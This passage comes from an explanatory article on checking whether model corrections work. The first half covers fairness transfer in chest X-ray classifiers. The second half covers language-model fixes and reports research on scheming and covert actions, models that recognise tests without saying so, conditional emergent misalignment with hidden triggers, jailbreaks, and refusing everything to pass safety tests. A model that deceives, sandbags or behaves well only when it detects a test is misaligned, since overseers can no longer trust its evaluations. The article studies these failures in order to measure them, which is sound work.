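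They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. There was one network for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three repetitions. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, and "no finding", meaning a healthy image.

The six methods were ordinary training and five alternatives:

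- ReSample changes how often the network sees each group.
- GroupDRO is the method from the Waterbirds experiments.
- DANN is an adversarial method, much like Learning Not to Learn, that removes information about the attribute from the activations.
- CDANN does the same, but separately for each diagnosis.
- MA averages the network's weights over the course of training. It is a general aid to generalisation and does not target any attribute.

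The external images came from five other collections: CheXpert (Stanford), NIH, SIIM (also from Bethesda), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr (Hanoi).

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the difference between two groups in the rate of missed illness. For the three diseases, this rate is the share of sick patients the network classifies as healthy. For "no finding", it is the share of sick patients the network labels "no finding". Like the gender gap in the biographies, the difference between groups is only an indirect measure of reliance.

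On the Boston test set, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, miss rates differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods such as GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. The same pattern held for other diseases and attributes.

The corrections had drawbacks that AUC does not measure. For "no finding", the fairer networks had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute. (A network is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk are ill.) Part of this is unavoidable, because when a disease is more common in one group, no imperfect classifier can have both equal error rates and equal calibration for the two groups. The fairer networks also had lower average precision and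 F1 scores for "no finding" and pleural effusion.

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 32,259 skin images from the ISIC archive and 6,800 photographs of the retina. The skin classifiers had gaps below two points, so there was little to correct. For the retina images, miss rates for ages 18 to 40 and 60 to 80 differed by 43 points, and corrections reduced the gaps with little loss of AUC. Both checks used test images from the same source as the training images, so they don't measure transfer to other sources.

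### Fairness at other hospitals

A network's overall AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation across networks between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap on the external images. For pleural effusion and age it was 0.98, so the networks that were fairest in Boston also tended to be fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were between 0 and 0.5.

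Fairness therefore transferred reasonably well in half of the combinations. Yang and colleagues' heading, that local fairness does not transfer, overstates this result. But a hospital can't know in advance whether fairness will transfer in its own case.

The size of the external gaps also depends on the mix of hospitals. Yang and colleagues apparently merged the five external collections. Patients over 80 account for 22.6% of the images in PadChest and 0.9% in NIH, so a difference between the oldest and youngest patients in the merged data is partly a difference between PadChest's hospital in Spain and NIH's in Maryland. CheXpert is the only external collection that records race, so every external result on race comes from one institution.

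The gap between two groups' error rates at a new hospital equals the gap at the old one plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changes. For example, an uncorrected network trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy X-rays had no significant gap between the sexes there. On the Boston images, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. A test at the training hospital could not have predicted the difference between these increases.

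Unequal prevalence explains only part of the gaps. Yang and colleagues also built a test set in which disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

They turned scores into diagnoses using a separate threshold for each data set, the one that gave the best F1 score there. A hospital could do this only if it had already labelled many of its own images. If they had kept the threshold from Boston, the external gaps could have been larger or smaller.

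### When readable information is a warning

A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice. They applied each rule to the networks whose AUC in Boston was within 5% of the best ordinary network's. Then they measured how much the chosen network's external gap exceeded the smallest external gap among those networks. They did this for 42 combinations of hospital, task and attribute, 16 of them from CheXpert.

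Two selection rules did better on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Both picked the network whose activations were least useful to a classifier predicting the patient's age, sex or race. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes information about these attributes, had the smallest average excess gap.

The reported P values for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they shouldn't add much confidence. The tests appear to compare 1,000 resampled averages for each rule, so drawing more resamples would make the P values smaller without adding any evidence. The 42 combinations also aren't independent, because they share the same few collections and candidate networks.

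This finding seems to contradict the earlier result from the biographies that a network may contain information without using it. If readable information were harmless, we would not expect networks with less of it to transfer more fairly.

If changing the age information never changes the output for any input, the network gives the same answers at every hospital with or without that information. But a test at the training hospital can only show that the output doesn't depend on the age information for the patients tested there. The output may still depend on that information for other patients or scanners.

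A network can use age to close a gap in miss rates between old and young patients. Suppose the training hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray most patients over 80, and the poorer image lowers the evidence for an enlarged heart by 1 point. A network that detects old age can add 1 point for these patients, which makes the miss rates equal. At a second hospital, everyone gets the same good image, but the network still adds the point. It then misses fewer sick patients among the old than among the young and raises more false alarms for the old. Choosing the network with the smallest gap at the training hospital would favour this one. A network with no age information could not have closed the gap this way.

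This is only a possible explanation, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. A simpler reading of their results is that networks containing more readable demographic information may also use it more. Across the networks with reasonable accuracy, those that contained more demographic information also had larger gaps in Boston, with correlations of 0.82 for "no finding" and age and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex. Either way, finding such information is a reason to check more carefully whether a network relies on it, but does not by itself show that a correction failed.

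Removing the information is also not always right. Yang and colleagues point out that sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a good classifier may need it. They add that forcing error rates to be equal can lower performance for every group.

### Pleural effusion and the patient's sex

Two corrected networks may be equally accurate even if one contains much more information about the shortcut than the other. Müller and Berens (2026) looked for such differences using CheXpert X-rays in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They selected training images so that 95% showed either a man with a pleural effusion or a woman without one. About half of the images showed men, and about half showed an effusion.

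They tested the networks on the original test set, a balanced one where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and an inverted one where 95% of the images had the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training. Each network's last layer before the outputs had only four units. With every method except the adversarial one, two of these units fed the diagnosis and two fed a prediction of the patient's sex.

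Rebalancing showed the network the rare combinations more often. The adversarial method trained it against a classifier for sex. The other three methods penalised a measure of statistical dependence between the two pairs of units: distance correlation, mutual information estimated by a small extra network (MINE), or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Müller and Berens also combined each method with rebalancing.

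In the table, "sex readable" is how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the patient's sex from the units that fed the diagnosis, where 50% is chance. The AUCs on the original and balanced test sets were the same to two decimal places.

| Correction | AUC, balanced | AUC, inverted | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
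| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| MINE and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

The uncorrected network did slightly worse than guessing on the inverted set, so it relied heavily on sex. Rebalancing alone raised the AUC to 0.84, and MINE raised it to 0.85. These results are effectively equal, since the standard deviation between training runs was 3 to 5 points. But the AUC alone doesn't show that the patient's sex was readable in 67% of cases after rebalancing and in only 52% after MINE.

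Readability also predicted the AUC poorly. Sex was less readable after adversarial training with rebalancing than after rebalancing alone (61% compared with 67%), but the AUC on the inverted set was 12 points lower. The adversarial training may have damaged useful information, as null-space projection did.

Müller and Berens suspect that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula suggests a more basic problem. MMD measures whether the two pairs of units have the same distribution, and two quantities can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent. If both pairs carried identical copies of the patient's sex, the penalty would be zero. On a third data set, of handwritten digits with stroke thickness as the shortcut, MMD with rebalancing made thickness more readable, at 98% compared with 80% before any correction.

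The corrections made more difference when the shortcut and the label were more strongly linked. For the digits, they barely helped until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training images, and at 98% the best ones raised the AUC on the inverted set by 25 to 30 points. For effusion and sex, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing, however, got worse above 90%. Because a correction that looks unnecessary or effective at one strength may behave differently at another, testers should measure how strongly the shortcut and the label are correlated at each hospital.

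On retinal scans with an artificial filter as the shortcut, the model did transfer better when the filter was less readable. With rebalancing alone, the filter was readable in 80% of cases and the AUC on the inverted set was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Adding distance correlation lowered readability to 55% and raised the AUC to 0.98, with little variation between runs.

All test images in each experiment came from the same collection as its training images. An inverted test set imitates a hospital where one correlation has reversed and everything else has stayed the same, but no real hospital differs in only that way. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the network trained with MINE would be fairer than the rebalanced network at another hospital. Running both networks on MIMIC-CXR, which has effusion labels and records the patient's sex, would be an easy way to test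 this.

### Why an external score is hard to interpret

A network can score lower at a new hospital even if it did not rely on a shortcut. Scanners and image processing can blur or hide signs of disease. The new hospital's cases may also be harder. For example, all the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Label conventions also differ. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled as showing pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was less often the case for the NIH and Indiana labels.

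*Calibration* also changes. Zech and colleagues plotted actual against predicted risk, where the slope should be 1. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for one trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. Miscalibration may leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so the AUC can look acceptable while a fixed threshold flags far too many or far too few patients.

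A model's performance can drop even between groups of patients at the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution, with data collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Prevalence can change some scores a great deal without any change in the network. Zech and colleagues set thresholds so that the network trained at two hospitals caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. Of the patients it flagged, 49% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana, although the AUCs were almost the same (0.805 and 0.815). F1 also depends on prevalence.

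A stable score across hospitals can also mislead, because hospitals share many practices, such as treating a collapsed lung with a chest drain. A network that relies on drains could do well at every hospital in a study and still miss collapsed lungs that haven't been treated.

### A test that separates the causes

A more informative external test would include these steps:

1. Run the uncorrected network at both hospitals alongside the corrected one. If the corrections involved extra training, include a control with the same amount of ordinary training.
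2. Add the artifact to images from each hospital, and remove it where possible, with a patch of the same size as a control. Count how many answers change.
3. Compare the hospitals on patients with the same share of disease and similar age, severity and department, and also report the results for all patients.
4. Have the same doctors label a sample from both places by the same rule.
5. Report the AUC for each hospital separately, and the error rates both at the original threshold and at one reset for the new hospital.

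Suppose that a correction for chest drains gave these invented results:

| Network | AUC, training hospital | AUC, new hospital | Answers changed by an added drain, training hospital | Answers changed by an added drain, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.78 | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected | 0.88 | 0.81 | 2% | 2% |

The correction nearly ended the network's reliance on drains in both places, and the drop between hospitals shrank from 12 points to 7. The remaining 7 points come from something else, such as the scanners, the patients, the labels or a different shortcut. Steps 3 and 4 could narrow this down. A tester without the uncorrected network for comparison would see only the 7-point drop and might wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

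If the last figure were 12% instead of 2%, the correction would have worked for the training hospital's drains but not for drains that look different at other hospitals. If the uncorrected network had scored 0.89 at the new hospital, the external score alone would have suggested that the network needed no correction, even though adding a drain changed one in five of its answers.

The paired test works only for an artifact that someone can name and edit. Nobody can paste in every effect of how a hospital takes and stores X-rays, and Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most parts of the image. If the disease is equally common in each hospital's training data, this signature no longer helps a network predict the disease. Comparing a network trained on such data with an ordinary one shows how much the signature contributed.

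The external sample must also be large enough. With Indiana's 39 cases of pneumonia, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.815 was 14 points wide, so a three-point gain from a correction would be too small to detect. Comparing the two networks case by case would be more precise, as with Waterbirds. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate a model's generalisation when no outside data exist.

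Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment. They argue that regulators should monitor these systems' performance in real use, including any decline in fairness, and that hospitals should keep tracking results for each patient group after deployment.

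## Fixing behaviour in large language models

Developers of large language models also have to check whether a correction worked, but they are often correcting a behaviour. A model may flatter its users, deceive the people it works for, or give harmful advice after training on bad examples. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

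Most of the tests for bandages have a counterpart for language models. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a simple example of a behaviour to correct. A model might correctly answer Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but agree with a user who thinks it is Sydney.

| Test for a bandage | Counterpart for flattery |
|---|---|
| Paste bandages into images of every class | Add the user's opinion to each question, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and count the changed answers |
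| Accuracy on the worst group | Score under the worst kind of pressure, such as a stated belief or repeated objections |
| Sensitivity along the CAV | Change in the answer when the activations move along a "flattery" direction |
| Probe for the bandage | Probe that predicts from the activations whether the model is about to give in |
| Clean accuracy | Whether the model still agrees with users who are right, solves maths problems and follows instructions |
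| Images from another hospital | Conversations unlike those used to develop the fix |
| Refitting the last layer on skewed data | Brief further fine-tuning, to see whether the flattery returns |

Comparing a question about a capital city with and without the user's opinion is a fairly clean test, because the opinion doesn't change the correct answer. There is no agreed pair of prompts like this for deception. A model needs a motive or an opportunity to deceive, and adding either to the prompt also changes the task.

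A bandage pasted into an image is always present, but a prompt designed to induce a trait may not produce it. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), only 61% of replies to such prompts showed the trait. Testers therefore have to score the replies and confirm that the uncorrected model misbehaves.

### Covert actions before and after training

Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied scheming, a form of deception in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behaviour. As a measurable stand-in for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

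Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Researchers used it to reduce scheming, then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, all far from the training tasks. Like images from other hospitals, these environments show whether the correction holds outside the training data. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had previously trained into them, although further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

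The drop is large, but the models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often mentioned that the task was probably a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get a good score and could still deceive people in real use. Let *p* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *A* its rate of covert actions in those tests, and *U* its rate in the others. The measured rate is

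R = pA + (1 − p)U

Suppose a model deceives 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If training only raises how often it recognises the test from 40% to 90%, the measured deception rate falls from 12.4% to 2.9%, although the model is as deceptive as before whenever it does not recognise the test.

The formula also limits how much of the fall awareness can explain. If awareness lowers the rate, then before the training o3's rate in tests it did not recognise was at least 13%. The trained model could have kept that rate only if it recognised at least 97% of the tests. Awareness could still account for part of the fall. If the model recognised 80% of the tests, its rate in the others could be as high as 2%, five times the measured 0.4%.

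Schoen and colleagues edited the model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, then let the model continue. This is fairer than comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't, because less realistic environments may also be less tempting. Adding the remarks made covert actions rarer, and removing them made covert actions more common. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out awareness of being tested as a partial cause of the improvement.

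This is the closest the study comes to a matched pair, since the environment stays the same and only the remark changes. But deleting a remark from the text may not remove the corresponding information from the activations, just as deleting pronouns from biographies left other signs of gender.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it is aware of being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so the usual measure of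 counting unprompted mentions would have shown a fall in awareness.

To study silent awareness, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, which is a model with a known property that researchers can use to check their methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model that it belonged to this family:

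| Prompts | Nothing said about testing | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign is clearly tied to the idea of a test, since a statement that there was no test removed the sign almost completely. Without such a statement, the model showed the sign mostly on exam-style questions and seldom on harmful requests, although harmful requests sometimes made the original model suspect a test. The experiment therefore covers only one kind of test awareness, and probably not the kind that matters most in tests for deception.

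Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the activations before it appeared. Linear probes had a median AUC of 0.66, a method that translates activations into likely words had 0.72, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.63. These are medians over four sets of prompts for the best version of each method. On one set, all three were close to chance.

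A shortcut had affected one of the test sets. One probe had an AUC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles but 0.44 to 0.49 on the other three sets. The first word of each puzzle prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Someone who tested the probe only on the puzzles would have thought it could detect awareness.

Probes for deception can also mislead. Earlier probes, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, had AUCs of 0.96 or more on new cases of strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares a probe refitted for a new prompt with one left unchanged. Both were perfect on held-out examples where the model complied. When the user was presented as a rival, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials. The unchanged probe could still read the truth from the model, so the refitted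 probe's low score did not show that the model had stopped representing it. A change in a probe's score after a correction may therefore come from refitting the probe, much as a re-estimated concept activation vector may point in a different direction.

The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, one found that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects in open-weight models. Another found effects that varied in size and direction between models.

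A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always invalidate the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness that comes from the task itself. A model asked to manage a power station may suspect a test because it has never had access to a power station, but it would be just as suspicious at a real one, so the test could still predict its behaviour there. Clues that exist only in the test, such as an implausible e-mail address, are a bigger problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

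Image classifiers don't have this problem in the same form. A skin classifier may react to traces left by an editing program, but nothing in its training would make it behave better when it detects them.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Some corrections for language models work directly on the activations, as projection does for bandages. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed one called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). One of its targets was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave more broadly. For instance, after training on code with security holes, models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

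*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the steps of CAFT:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of the change, or break it into features with a sparse autoencoder, as SHIFT does for the biographies.
3. Pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune again, this time projecting those directions out of the activations at selected layers.

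The projection is

h ← h − Q Qᵀ h

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one. It differs from the bandage formula in that it sets the coordinates to zero instead of moving them to those of a typical clean example.

A single linear layer shows why this should help. Suppose the score is *w* · *h*, where *h* has already been projected. Each training step changes *w* by a multiple of *h*, which has no component along Q, so the layer can't learn to use the concept. For the same reason, fine-tuning with the projection can't undo any reliance on the concept that *w* already had. In a deep network, later layers might reconstruct the concept from what remains, as AION-1 did with the extent of galaxies.

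Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks whose questions contained a misleading cue, much like the trap sets for skin images. On emergent misalignment, CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without reducing performance on the kind of data used for training. This is good evidence that the model generalised differently on the questions tested, but general questions may not contain the cue that triggers the behaviour.

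### Bringing the training cue back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed how much such questions can miss. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment other than CAFT: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general.

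In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it pairs of similar questions. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. For a question about making quick money, adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate from zero to 4.3%.

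These pairs correspond to images with and without a bandage, but they are less exact because a question about the maritime industry also calls for different advice. Testers can control for this by giving the same prompts to a model without the bad training. Dubiński and colleagues did this in another experiment, where they trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. When the test prompts also mentioned teaching, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from a model trained on secure code.

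They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue in this case was an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code:

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% |

Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90%. The mixing had suppressed the behaviour on ordinary questions but not on prompts that looked like the training data.

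Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, about ten times the rate without it. The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, from three trained models each answering eight questions 100 times. Some misalignment probably remains, because the model gave no misaligned answers before any fine-tuning, but the small count makes the rate uncertain.

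Inoculation prompting failed in a test where researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of cases when the prompt used a format from the training data. With inoculation, nine of ten models rarely or never did so, but the rate was close to 100% when the test prompt repeated the inoculation instruction. Instructions with the opposite meaning could also trigger the behaviour, and testers could not have listed every such trigger in advance.

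*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after further training. In one case, a model had learned a harmful change that did not appear in its answers when it reasoned first, so testers should also question the model with its reasoning switched off. The paper recommends using the same AI judge before and after training so that the judge's biases cancel. This works only if the training doesn't also change something that affects the judge, such as the style of the answers. Activation readings need another control because they respond to any fine-tuning. The paper compares them with readings from a model given a matched amount of harmless fine-tuning, much like the control networks that Anders and colleagues used.

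### Scoring a fix on many benchmarks

The Waterbirds dataset has four predefined groups, but nobody can list every situation in which a language model might flatter or deceive. Testers have to choose a set of benchmarks instead, and the result can depend on which ones they choose.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop fixes for ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks). The agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open models and received a score for each attempt. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

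closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists flattery in 40% of cases before the fix and 70% afterwards, the fix has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so one low fraction lowers it sharply. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. The score is similar in spirit to worst-group accuracy.

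The agents never saw the test questions. For each of the ten failures, a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely, and the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The hidden benchmarks varied in difficulty. The one for power seeking consisted of other games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising, while the one for hidden malicious instructions required the model to use tools, a format the agents had not worked on.

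The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed a different test for those methods. They used Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test for up to five turns and tries to provoke the failure. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods improved the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length.

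The size of the improvement varied widely. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on the deception benchmarks, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the 85% figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In the Petri conversations, the winning method lowered the deception rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible rating. The rating for malicious instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

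Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to optimise. The winning method against malicious instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it. In three similar experiments on jailbreaks, the agents improved results on the benchmark they were scored on, while the average change on the others was close to zero. Success on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the behaviour has changed in general.

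Applying the same method to models up to 4.7 times larger preserved the gains. This shows that the method works on other models, whereas testing a classifier at another hospital shows how one finished model performs in a new setting.

A model can also pass safety tests by refusing everything, like the skin classifier that calls every mole benign. In the jailbreak experiments, fixes were therefore rejected if they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. The share of harmless requests answered fell as low as 6%, when at least 58% was required. In a larger experiment that targeted ten kinds of harm in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0 but failed this check, and the best attempt that passed got 21.6.

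The checks on general ability were weaker. Chen and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the corrected model's confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. The samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every reported method passed. The researchers acknowledge that this check can rule out only a collapse in general ability.

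One of the winning methods used its training data to guard against overcorrection. To train a model to contradict false claims, it used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to confirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

The researchers in the ten-harm experiments also checked whether fixing one failure made another worse, as happened with some of the UrbanCars corrections. Of 340 attempts on the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 improved all ten harms, but 135 made the model somewhat more willing to help with harmful tasks. Only two did so by enough to be rejected. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model remark more often that it was being tested, but this check would miss a model that recognised a test without saying so.

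Even a broad audit can miss a serious problem. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in those incidents. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Recovery after further fine-tuning

Another test comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. Testers briefly fine-tune the corrected model and check whether the removed ability returns.

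Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran this test on networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network learned to recognise when a logical formula was true. The formula had several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 15, 11 and 10 are all on", and it was true if any clause was. The researchers then erased one clause in three ways:

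- **Gradient ascent** trains the network to do worse on examples of that clause.
- **The task-vector method** strengthens the clause by fine-tuning, measures how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights.
- **Distillation** trains a student network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

They counted how many passes through the fine-tuning data each network needed to recognise at least 80% of the cases of the erased clause again. The table gives the medians:

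| Erasure | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs did not recover) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% did not recover) |
| Distillation | 17 | No recovery | No recovery |

The last column is the most informative because examples of other clauses don't show the network what the erased clause was, so the ability must have come back from something left in the weights. After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the weights that encoded the clause pointed in almost exactly their original direction, but after distillation they were nearly perpendicular to it.

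Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the recovery reversed the erasure. They split each change in the weights into a part along the line of the erasure and a part perpendicular to it. The share along the line was close to 1, whereas a random change in four dimensions would average about 0.42. This measure ignores the sign, so it would also be close to 1 if the weights had moved further from their original values. A reversal is more likely, because the ability returned.

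Fast recovery during fine-tuning is evidence of suppression, but it doesn't prove that the model was still using what had been removed. The researchers had chosen erasure settings that left the network unable to recognise any cases of the target clause but still able to recognise other clauses. Fine-tuning then changed the weights, so the recovery test measured a different network from the erased one. Similarly, a bird classifier that hardly uses the background after last-layer retraining could quickly learn to use it again.

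Relearning speed also needs a baseline, because some things are easy to learn from scratch. The distilled student had never been trained on the erased clause and needed 17 passes to learn it. The model treated with gradient ascent needed only 7, which suggests that it had kept some of the knowledge. But slow relearning wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, since different fine-tuning data might bring it back faster.

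These networks have only two layers, and a behaviour such as deception is much less clearly defined than a logical clause. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines the same kind of recovery in language models and links it to syntax. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant only to keep it out of the output. Recovery is a failure for the first kind but expected for the second.

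Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This would be a natural way to check whether a corrected behaviour returns, because developers often keep training a model after correcting it. Fine-tuning on flattering answers would be less useful, since almost any model will learn to flatter from them. A better test trains the corrected model on harmless, unrelated data and gives the same training to a comparable model that never had the fault. If flattery then rises from 1% to 30% of answers in the corrected model but only from 1% to 2% in the other, the correction left much of the behaviour in the weights, even though users would have seen it in only 1% of answers before the further training.
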